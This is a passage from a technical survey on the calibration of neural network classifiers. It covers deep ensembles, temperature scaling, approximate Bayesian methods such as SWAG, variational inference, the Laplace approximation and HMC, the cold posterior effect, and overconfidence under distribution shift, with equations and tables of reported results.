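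For two-class problems, Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measure the direction of miscalibration with

$$D(f) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - f(X))^2 - f(X)(1 - f(X))\bigr],$$

where $f(X)$ is the predicted probability of label 1. $D$ is zero for a calibrated model, and it is higher for more confident models with the same Brier score. Averaging lowers the first term by the variance of the members' predictions and raises $f(1-f)$ by the same amount, so $D$ falls by twice the variance. Two calibrated models that differ at all therefore can't have a calibrated average.

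They also tested this with ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100:

| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each temperature scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Averaging improved the calibration of the overconfident networks but raised the ECE of the well-calibrated ones from 2.1% to 13.2%. More than half of the final ECE probably comes from the 7.6-point rise in accuracy, and the rest from lower confidence. The NLL still fell from 1.07 to 0.859, which follows from the convexity argument, so an ensemble can have a much lower loss but much worse calibration than its members.

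Ensembles can also be underconfident outside image recognition. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used ensembles to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The individual networks were well calibrated. The ensembles were still fairly well calibrated, but they had a higher ECE than almost all of their members. Temperature scaling corrected their underconfidence.

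### Average first, then recalibrate

Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the probabilities first and then fitting a single temperature $T$ to the result, as in the last row of the CIFAR-100 results. This method replaces each $\bar p_k$ with $\bar p_k^{1/T}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The best $T$ was below 1 in all their experiments, so the correction raised the ensembles' confidence.

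Recalibrating an ensemble matters most when training data are scarce. In one experiment, 30 networks were trained with mixup on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, 300 of which were set aside for fitting the temperature. The ECE was 5.4% for single networks, 17.8% for the plain ensemble and 2.1% for the recalibrated ensemble. In a similar experiment with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, even a small ensemble was less well calibrated than a single network. The ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen.

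Another option is to divide every member's logits by one shared temperature, chosen so that their averaged prediction is calibrated. The members then stay slightly overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery found that this works about as well, and *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) confirms it. Scaling after averaging has the advantage that it can't change the ensemble's predicted class.

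Whether it is better to scale before or after averaging may depend on the data the ensemble is used on. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders for ensembles of three networks. On ordinary test data, scaling after averaging gave a lower ECE on five of eight data sets. On shifted data, such as scans from a different machine, scaling each member first was better, probably because it leaves the ensemble underconfident, which offsets some of the overconfidence that the shift causes.

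### Ensembles and mixed images

Mixup's blended labels already lower confidence, and averaging lowers it again. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* measured the combined effect in ensembles of four Wide ResNets:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.7% | 0.8% | 82.7% | 2.1% |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 6.2% | 83.9% | 9.4% |
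| Mixup for selected classes | 97.0% | 1.9% | 83.7% | 5.2% |
| AugMix | 97.4% | 0.6% | 84.2% | 5.1% |

Mixup improved accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but made the ensembles clearly underconfident. Strong label smoothing also harmed calibration, which supports the explanation that soft labels cause the harm. The proposed fix checks each class on validation images after every epoch and applies mixup only to the classes on which the network is overconfident. It removed most of the harm to calibration on CIFAR-10 but only about half on CIFAR-100.

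AugMix combines several distorted copies of the same image and keeps the original label, so it should not cause underconfidence if soft labels are the cause. The CIFAR-10 result is consistent with this, but on CIFAR-100 the ECE with AugMix was more than twice that with ordinary training, so soft labels may not be the only cause. The harm also depends on the data set. On ImageNet, mixup raised the ECE of a kind of ensemble that needs fewer computing resources only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

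### Can one larger network do the same?

An ensemble of four networks uses four times the computation of one, and a single larger network with the same computation might perform just as well. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) tested this by comparing an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets with one wider ResNet of the same depth. The ensemble and the single network both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way.

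They then measured, image by image, how much ensembling and widening each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two methods helped on largely the same images, with their improvements correlated at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer images. One would expect about the same correlation between two ensembles, or two single networks, with matching performance.

A second test measured how well performance on ordinary data predicts performance on shifted data, using 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks in accuracy, NLL and Brier score. They were also no better calibrated on shifted data than single networks that were equally well calibrated on ordinary data.

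The comparison matched the wide network to the ensemble by performance, not size. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, describe the wide network as four times as wide as one ResNet-18, which would give it roughly 16 times as many weights, or four times as many as the ensemble. Models with the same Brier score can also differ in calibration, and widening made some networks more overconfident in the experiments of Guo and colleagues. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, because training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy.

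Dern and colleagues support the challenge with a theorem about random-features models that predict a number. If each model has more features than training examples and fits the training data exactly, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. A finite ensemble is close to a single model with the same total number of features. Disagreement between members then measures how much a prediction would change if the model were wider, which generally isn't uncertainty in the usual statistical sense. Because these models don't learn their features, the theorem may not capture benefits that come from networks learning different features.

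Making ensemble members more different doesn't restore the advantage either. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) examined nearly 600 ensembles and found that encouraging members to disagree could help ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Using larger networks as members helped far more than mixing architectures or training methods.

The strongest evidence that an ensemble can outperform a single larger model comes from language models trained on limited text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens and tuned the weight decay for each size. From four sizes of up to 1.4 billion parameters, they estimated that a single model's loss would level off at 3.43 however large it became. For ensembles of 300-million-parameter models, the estimated limit was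 3.34, and three members were enough to get below 3.43. Training the members for more epochs with less weight decay lowered the estimated limit to 3.27, although each member overfitted more.

These limits are extrapolations, but the result for three members was measured directly. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that a single network tends to learn only some of the useful features in the data, while separately trained networks learn different ones. If that is right, a larger network can't always replace an ensemble when data are scarce.

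Their results concern loss, not calibration, and they averaged logits instead of probabilities. The guarantee on the loss still holds because cross-entropy is convex in the logits, but the limit on confidence doesn't. In the example with three networks, averaging the logits gives class A a probability of 0.89, above the members' average confidence of 0.86.

### Cheaper ensembles and large pretrained models

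An ordinary ensemble multiplies the cost of training, storage and prediction by the number of members. Cheaper versions let the members share most of their weights:

- **BatchEnsemble** multiplies each shared weight matrix, entry by entry, by a matrix $r s^\top$. Each member learns only its own vectors $r$ and $s$.
- **LoRA-Ensemble** freezes a pretrained model and gives each member small additional matrices to train.
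- **SV-Ensemble** splits each pretrained weight matrix into fixed directions and their strengths (its singular vectors and singular values). Each member learns its own strengths, along with small additive terms and its own output layer.

Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) introduced SV-Ensemble in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*. For eight members built on BERT, an older pretrained language model, an ordinary ensemble adds 700% to the number of parameters, LoRA-Ensemble adds 10.3% and SV-Ensemble adds 1%. Both of these methods save memory but not computation, since every member must still process each input. Distillation, which trains one network to imitate the ensemble, also reduces the computation needed for prediction. Kim and colleagues distilled eight language models into one of the original size and kept 83% of the ensemble's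 improvement in loss.

Turkoglu and colleagues compared these methods on fine-tuned models. DINO and DINOv2 are image models pretrained without labels, and LLaMA-2 is a language model, here with 7 billion parameters. The figures are ECEs:

| Task and model | Single | Ordinary ensemble | LoRA-Ensemble | SV-Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower species, DINO | 3.9% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, DINO | 6.2% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
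| Pet breeds, DINOv2 | 8.6% | 13.3% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 6.4% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Science questions, LLaMA-2 | 13.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% | 3.8% |

The ordinary ensemble improved calibration on every task except pet breeds, where training lasted only about 200 steps. On that task, ensembling raised accuracy from 81.4% to 89.2%, but the ensemble's ECE was 13.3%. The single networks' average confidence can't have been above 90%, because it differs from their accuracy by at most their ECE, and averaging their predictions can't raise it. Overconfidence alone therefore can't explain the ensemble's ECE, and the ensemble was probably underconfident.

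On the science questions, the ordinary three-member ensemble remained far too confident, and its accuracy was only about one point higher than the single model's. Members fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights probably give similar answers, so averaging them does little to lower confidence. SV-Ensemble did much better, but it had sixteen members rather than three.

On some of the image tasks, SV-Ensemble is well calibrated mainly because it restricts what fine-tuning can change, which removes most of the overconfidence even without averaging. A single model that trains only the strengths had an ECE of 1.1% on CIFAR-100 and 1.9% on pet breeds, slightly lower than the ensemble's on both, although the ensemble was more accurate. On the science questions, the same restriction lowered a single model's ECE only from 13.4% to 12.1%, and most of the improvement came with the ensemble.

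## Approximate Bayesian inference

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of a few separately trained networks, whereas Bayesian inference aims to average over every possible setting of the weights, in proportion to its probability given the training data. Many weight vectors usually fit the data about equally well but disagree about new inputs, and a single trained network uses only one of them. Averaging over them should therefore lower confidence on the inputs where they disagree.

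### The posterior predictive

The calculation starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing any data. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

Minus the logarithm of the product is the cross-entropy summed over the training set. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, minus its logarithm is a weight-decay penalty plus a constant. Ordinary training with weight decay therefore searches for the single most probable weight vector. The posterior predictive uses all of them:

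$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

As in an ensemble, the confidence of the averaged prediction cannot exceed the average confidence of the individual networks. The averaged prediction can be calibrated even when every network is overconfident. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) drew networks from a posterior and found CIFAR-10 test images for which the probability of the true class ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across networks.

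If the true weights are drawn from the prior and the labels are generated by the network with those weights, the posterior predictive is the correct probability given everything known. It is therefore guaranteed to be calibrated on average over problems generated this way. These assumptions are implausible for photographs, so calibration on real data remains an empirical question.

The integral has no closed form for a neural network. Numerical integration on a grid is infeasible because even two values per weight would require $2^{1000}$ grid points for a network of 1,000 weights. Most practical methods instead draw $S$ weight vectors from an approximate posterior and average their predictions.

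### Dropout and SWAG

Monte Carlo dropout needs the least work. Ordinary dropout switches off random units only during training. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed keeping dropout on during prediction and averaging the outputs of $S$ passes of each input through the network. Training doesn't change, but each prediction requires $S$ passes. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) says this can be loosely interpreted as sampling from a restrictive approximation to the posterior. With a fixed dropout rate, the amount of random switching stays the same regardless of how much training data there is, whereas a true posterior narrows as data accumulate.

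SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian), which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes its samples from the path of SGD:

1. Train the network, then continue with a fairly high constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around a region of low loss.
2. Record the weights about once per epoch. Keep their running mean, the variance of each weight, and the last 20 or so deviations from the mean.
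3. Treat the posterior as a normal distribution with that mean and a covariance built from the variances and the stored deviations.
4. Draw weight vectors from it, recompute the batch-normalization averages for each, and average the predictions.

SWAG requires some extra epochs of training, memory for about 20 copies of the network, and $S$ forward passes per prediction. It relies on the movement of SGD resembling the spread of the posterior, but that movement also depends on the learning rate and batch size.

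### Variational inference

Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member $q$ closest to the posterior. The usual family is a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters. The search minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\Bigl[-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\Bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(w)\bigr).$$

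The first term is the training loss averaged over weights drawn from $q$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from the prior, which grows without limit as $q$ shrinks to a single point, so the optimized $q$ must keep some spread.

Early variational methods trained large networks poorly. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim et al., 2024) introduced IVON, an optimizer that takes about as much computation per step as Adam. Each step draws weights $w = m + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $m$ is the mean and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and computes the gradient at $w$. IVON estimates the curvature $h$ of the loss from the product of the gradient and $(w-m)/\sigma^2$. It then updates $m$ and sets $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{n(h+\delta)}$, where $\delta$ is the weight decay. The more sensitive the loss is to a weight, the narrower that weight's distribution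 becomes.

Shen and colleagues tested the result with the mean weights alone and with an average over 64 draws:

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 6.6% | 64.1% | 27.8% |
| SGD | 76.6% | 3.8% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| IVON, mean weights | 77.3% | 3.5% | 74.5% | 15.2% |
| IVON, 64 draws averaged | 77.5% | 2.2% | 75.1% | 2.1% |

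The network was a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet and an 18-layer one on CIFAR-100. The last two rows come from the same training, so they isolate the effect of averaging. On CIFAR-100, averaging reduced ECE by 13 points and raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which is strong evidence that averaging over weights tempers confidence. However, each prediction takes 64 passes through the network. Temperature scaling brought Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet to an ECE of 1.3% on CIFAR-100 with one pass per prediction.

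### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation works on a network that someone has already trained. It has three steps:

1. Take the trained weights $\hat w$ as the peak of the posterior.
2. Compute the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at $\hat w$.
3. Replace the posterior by a normal distribution with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $H^{-1}$.

A more sharply curved minimum gives a narrower distribution. For a ResNet with 25 million weights, $H$ has about 600 trillion entries, so users simplify it or apply the method only to the last layer.

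In the last-layer form, the features $\phi(x)$ that feed the final layer stay fixed. For two classes the logit is $w^\top\phi(x)$. If $w$ is normally distributed, so is the logit, with mean $m = \hat w^\top\phi(x)$ and variance $v = \phi(x)^\top H^{-1}\phi(x)$. It remains to average the sigmoid over this distribution. The sigmoid $\sigma(z)$ is close to the normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,z)$, which has the same slope at zero. The average of $\Phi$ over a normal variable has an exact formula, and translating it back into a sigmoid gives

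$$p(y=1\mid x, D) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

For a mean logit of 6, the trained network alone gives a probability of $\sigma(6) = 0.998$. If the logit has a variance of 9, the denominator is $\sqrt{1 + 9\pi/8} \approx 2.13$, so the averaged prediction is $\sigma(2.82) \approx 0.94$. Numerical integration gives 0.957, so the formula lowers confidence slightly too much here. With a variance of 1, the probability would fall only to 0.994, so averaging matters little unless the weights are quite uncertain.

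The denominator acts as a temperature that differs between inputs. Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding formula for their own last layer in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* and note that temperature scaling is the special case in which the denominator is constant. For two classes, the denominator doesn't change the predicted class, just as temperature scaling doesn't.

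The approximation has a weakness that matters for overconfident networks. For a last layer with a normal prior of precision $\alpha$,

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top + \alpha I,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training example $i$. An example with a predicted probability of 0.5 contributes with weight 0.25, and one with 0.998 contributes with weight 0.002. Once training has driven confidence close to 100%, the data hardly affect $H$, and the choice of $\alpha$ largely determines how far confidence falls. Users can tune such settings on held-out data, which removes one advantage over temperature scaling. For example, *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) used 25,000 held-out ImageNet images to tune a variant of the method for a 50-layer ResNet.

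In their random-features model, Clarté and colleagues chose the strength of the prior by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. They then averaged the predictions over the full posterior. The resulting predictions were well calibrated even with many more parameters than examples, though the test error was higher.

### Posteriors that predict better when sharpened

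All these methods assume that the exact posterior is worth approximating. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) casts doubt on that. They sampled weights for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for a text network on IMDB film reviews. Their sampler adds noise to gradient descent so that it draws weights from the posterior instead of converging to a minimum. They then sharpened the posterior by raising it to the power $1/T$, where $T$ acts on the distribution over weights, not on the logits. With $T = 0.1$, every training example counts ten times, and as $T$ approaches zero, only the most probable weights remain.

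At $T = 1$, which corresponds to the true posterior, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. Below $T = 0.1$, accuracy, cross-entropy and ECE on CIFAR-10 all improved clearly. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were about 0.01 to 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect and found signs of it in earlier work, where several variational methods had multiplied the divergence from the prior by factors between 1/2 and 1/100,000 because this gave better results.

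Sharpening makes the sampled networks agree more, which should raise the confidence of their average. Since the ECE fell anyway, the average at $T = 1$ was probably underconfident.

An inaccurate sampler was the first suspect. On artificial data drawn from the prior, however, the sampler agreed with a more exact method and $T = 1$ was best. That leaves the model of the labels and the prior, and researchers have offered three explanations:

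- **Curated labels.** Aitchison proposed in 2020 that benchmark labels carry more information than the model assumes. If an image enters the data set only when three people independently give it the same label, the probability of that agreement is $p_y^3$, so the label should count three times. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), this accounts for only part of the effect.
- **Data augmentation.** Training on altered copies of each image increases the effective amount of data, but the usual formula still counts each image once. Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, and the effect disappeared.
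- **The prior.** Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNets from their standard normal prior and found that a typical one favoured the same few classes for every image. Changing the variance of the prior did not remove the effect, which also grew with the size of the network in a separate test.

*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the cold posterior effect with curation, data augmentation and the prior each acting alone, so the effect need not have a single cause. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect can occur only if the posterior underfits. This is compatible with all three explanations, since in each the data have too little influence relative to the prior.

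### Very long sampling runs

Izmailov and colleagues tried to sample the posterior as exactly as possible, however much computation it took. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push and simulates its motion over the posterior with gradients from the whole training set. In the long run, HMC produces samples from the true posterior. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, one sample took 70,248 gradient steps. The full run of three chains, on 512 specialized processors, needed as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

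They compared HMC with an ensemble of 50 networks, with variational inference, with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD, a cheap sampler that adds noise to SGD) and with a single network. The corrupted images have added noise, blur and similar damage. Agreement is the share of ordinary test images on which a method predicts the same class as HMC:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Agreement with HMC |
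|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (between chains) |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Single network (SGD) | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |

On ordinary images, HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood, but its advantage in calibration was smaller. The single network was very overconfident and had the worst ECE, while the other methods had similar ECEs and were all somewhat underconfident. The ensemble and variational inference followed the diagonal of the reliability diagram most closely, so HMC was not the best calibrated even though it approximated the posterior most faithfully. On corrupted images, HMC lost its advantage entirely, and a single network did better than HMC when the corruption was severe.

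Even these runs may not have covered the whole posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the samples and found that the three chains differed in accuracy by up to 8% on some corruptions, which suggests that the chains explored different regions.

Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the cold posterior effect is largely an artefact of data augmentation, but their results on film reviews show that this can't be the whole explanation. With the same type of text network as Wenzel and colleagues, they found the best accuracy and log-likelihood at $T = 1$, although neither team used augmentation for text. One difference was the prior variance, which Izmailov and colleagues set to 1/40 instead of 1. Shen and colleagues also trained their image networks without sharpening the posterior, so good results at $T = 1$ don't require HMC.

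### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods, because the method uses neither a prior nor a posterior. Wilson and Izmailov reject that contrast in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). Networks trained from different starting points end up in different basins of low loss, whereas many methods called Bayesian explore only one basin. An ensemble can therefore approximate the posterior predictive distribution better. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) adds that a good estimate of the predictive integral requires only weights that fit well and make different predictions, not samples from the posterior. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, describe the ensemble as an approximate posterior made of spikes at several local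 peaks.

The HMC comparison supports this side. The ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than those of variational inference, which everyone accepts as Bayesian.

Others consider the connection between deep ensembles and Bayesian inference too loose. *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior* (2022) states that ensembles lack a proper Bayesian interpretation. Wild and colleagues analysed an idealized version of ensemble training in 2024 and concluded, according to Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, that an ensemble is Bayesian only if its members train jointly, with a loss term that pushes them apart.

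Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that an ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging if the prior is learned from the data by maximizing the marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihood over the prior, so it is largest when the prior puts all its mass on weights with the highest likelihood. The likelihood is constant across those weights, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. One such prior puts equal mass on each of $M$ trained networks that maximize the likelihood. This prior is also the posterior, so the ensemble's average is the exact posterior predictive.

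The theorem doesn't establish that a model is well calibrated. A distribution that puts all its probability on one trained network satisfies the same conditions, so a single overconfident network is just as Bayesian in this sense. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't determine which of the optimal priors gives the best uncertainty estimates. The theorem also assumes that some weights attain the highest likelihood, which isn't true of a network that classifies its training set perfectly unless something bounds the weights.

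Much of the dispute over whether ensembles are Bayesian is about definitions. An ensemble does not start from a fixed prior and compute the posterior, but it can approximate that posterior's predictions better than some methods that do.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has applied these methods to much larger networks, usually starting from pretrained weights. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) centres the prior on the pretrained weights of a vision transformer with 305 million parameters. Its variational method had lower test error and better uncertainty estimates than Monte Carlo dropout, SGLD and the Laplace approximation.

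*Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) makes a language model's neuron activations random instead of its weights. The resulting model had an ECE of 4.4%, compared with 6.0% for a matched ordinary model. Both models were trained on only about 20,000 examples and had accuracies below 18%, so the result is not evidence about language models of practical size.

Marković and colleagues provide the most informative test because they compare with temperature scaling. They fine-tuned DINOv3-Huge, a large successor to DINOv2, on ImageNet with three kinds of last layer. Their own layer keeps a normal distribution over its weights and updates it in closed form after each batch. It widens the distribution slightly before each update, because otherwise the variance would shrink towards zero as batches accumulate and the averaged prediction would become that of a single weight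 vector.

| Last layer | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with temperature scaling | 88.8% | 0.389 | 0.167 |
| Earlier variational last layer | 88.7% | 0.403 | 0.169 |
| Marković and colleagues' method | 89.0% | 0.374 | 0.163 |

The evaluation omits the ECE because its value depends on the choice of bins. The new layer has the best scores, and it matched the final performance of the cross-entropy network in half the training time. Its lower NLL is partly due to better accuracy, which comes from the fitted mean weights and not from averaging. The earlier variational layer, which learns its distribution by gradient descent, had a higher NLL than the temperature-scaled network.

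The advantage also depends on the task and the size of the model. When only the last layer was trained, the new method had the lowest NLL on all five smaller data sets with the largest DINOv3 model. With the smallest model, temperature scaling did better on three of the five. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling had a lower NLL than the new method even with the largest model (0.188 versus 0.203).

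## Calibration on shifted and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers measured most of the calibration errors reported so far on test data collected in the same way as the training data. In use, a network may receive blurred photographs, scans from a new machine, or objects that belong to none of its classes. Under such a distribution shift, accuracy usually falls more than confidence does, so even a previously calibrated network becomes overconfident.

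### Why confidence falls less than accuracy

A calibrated network can become miscalibrated when only the mix of inputs changes, because calibration requires its predictions to be right only on average over inputs with the same confidence. A network that gave the true class probabilities for every input would stay calibrated. Suppose a network reports 80% confidence on every photograph, and three quarters of the photographs are bright and one quarter are dim. If it is right on 90% of the bright ones and 50% of the dim ones, its overall accuracy is 80%, so it is calibrated. At a new site where every photograph is dim, it still reports 80% confidence but is right only 50% of the time, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

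Training also does not directly calibrate confidence on inputs unlike anything in the training set, because the cross-entropy depends only on the predictions for training examples. If none of these examples shows a road sign covered in snow, lowering the confidence on such signs does not reduce the loss. The network's confidence on them is a by-product of how it fits the training images.

### Confidence far from the training data

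In an extreme case, confidence rises to 100% as inputs move away from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from linear layers and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The proof follows an input $x$ outward along the ray $\alpha x$ as $\alpha$ grows:

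1. The regions are convex, so the ray can't return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them.
2. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha s_k + a_k$, where $s_k$ is the slope of the class along the ray.
3. The class with the largest slope pulls ahead of every other class in proportion to $\alpha$, so its softmax probability tends to one.

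Suppose the logits of two classes grow linearly with distance, with slopes of 0.4 and 0.1 and no constant terms. The logits differ by 3 at distance 10 and by 9 at distance 30, so the confidence rises from 0.953 to 0.9999 regardless of what the input shows.

The theorem holds for almost every direction unless two classes have identical slopes in every direction within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling does not help, because after dividing the logits by 2, the network still reaches the same confidences, at distances 20 and 60. The result depends on the architecture. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training points, so far away all logits approach zero and the predicted probabilities become equal.

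The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and no real image can lie arbitrarily far from the training data. In practice, however, the networks became highly confident at short distances. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for an MNIST network. When they moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the networks still assigned a confidence above 95% to at least 98.7% of them on each of four data sets.

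They also tested a loss that does require low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. It adds a penalty for confidence on noise images, including ones altered to make the network as confident as possible. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, the minimum for ten classes, without raising the test error. Confidence on photographs of house numbers, which the network never saw in training, fell from 80% to 26%. But on CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like the training images, it stayed at 76.4%. The penalty therefore works best on inputs that are easy to tell apart from the training data.

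### What a Bayesian last layer changes

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that averaging over the weights of the last layer alone is enough to keep confidence below 100% far from the data. This follows from the formula for the averaged two-class prediction, $\sigma(m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8})$. Far out along a ray, the last layer's features grow in proportion to the distance, so the mean logit $m$ grows linearly and its variance $v$ grows quadratically. The numerator and denominator therefore both grow linearly, and the confidence approaches a constant.

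In the example with slopes 0.4 and 0.1, the mean logit grows by 0.3 per unit of distance. If its standard deviation grows by 0.2 per unit, the confidence is 0.87 at distance 10, 0.91 at distance 30, and never more than 0.92. The general bound is

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \text{confidence}(\alpha x) \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert \mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

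where $\mu$ is the mean of the last-layer weights and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance, their variance in the direction where it is smallest. The result covers only two classes, a normal distribution over the weights and the approximate formula for the average. If the variance is very small in some direction, the bound is so close to one that it guarantees little.

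The experiments tested the Laplace approximation on noise images multiplied by 100. On four two-class problems, ordinary networks were at least 98.8% confident on average, and the Bayesian versions were between 51% and 68% confident. Part of this success comes from tuning, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance to make confidence low on noise and high on ordinary validation images. Average confidence also fell on ordinary test images, from 99.9% to 79.4% for the two MNIST digits that are hardest to tell apart. Networks of this type misclassify very few digits, so the Bayesian version's confidence was probably far too low.

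With more than two classes, the guarantee no longer applies, and the results were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method lowered average confidence to 17% for CIFAR-10 but left it at 99.9% for MNIST. Only treating all the layers clearly lowered it for MNIST. On images of house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, compared with 54.6% after temperature scaling.

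A confidence that levels off below one can still be much too high for a meaningless input. For the class probabilities to become equal far from the data, the variance of the logits must grow faster than the square of their mean. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, add a random function to the logits whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. The ratio in the formula then tends to zero, and the confidence tends to $1/K$ for $K$ classes. The function can be added to a Bayesian network that is already trained, and it leaves the mean logits unchanged.

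### The 2019 comparison under shift

Blurred or noisy photographs are much closer to the training data than enlarged noise is, so these limits say little about how methods perform on them. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured this directly. They compared seven methods: a single network, temperature scaling fitted on ordinary validation data, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, versions of the last two restricted to the last layer, and ensembles of ten networks. The shifts were different for each kind of data:

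- **Images.** They applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five severities to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. For MNIST they rotated the digits or moved them sideways.
- **Text.** They trained on ten newsgroup topics and tested on posts about ten others.
- **Advertisements.** They predicted clicks in a data set of 37 million examples and replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values.

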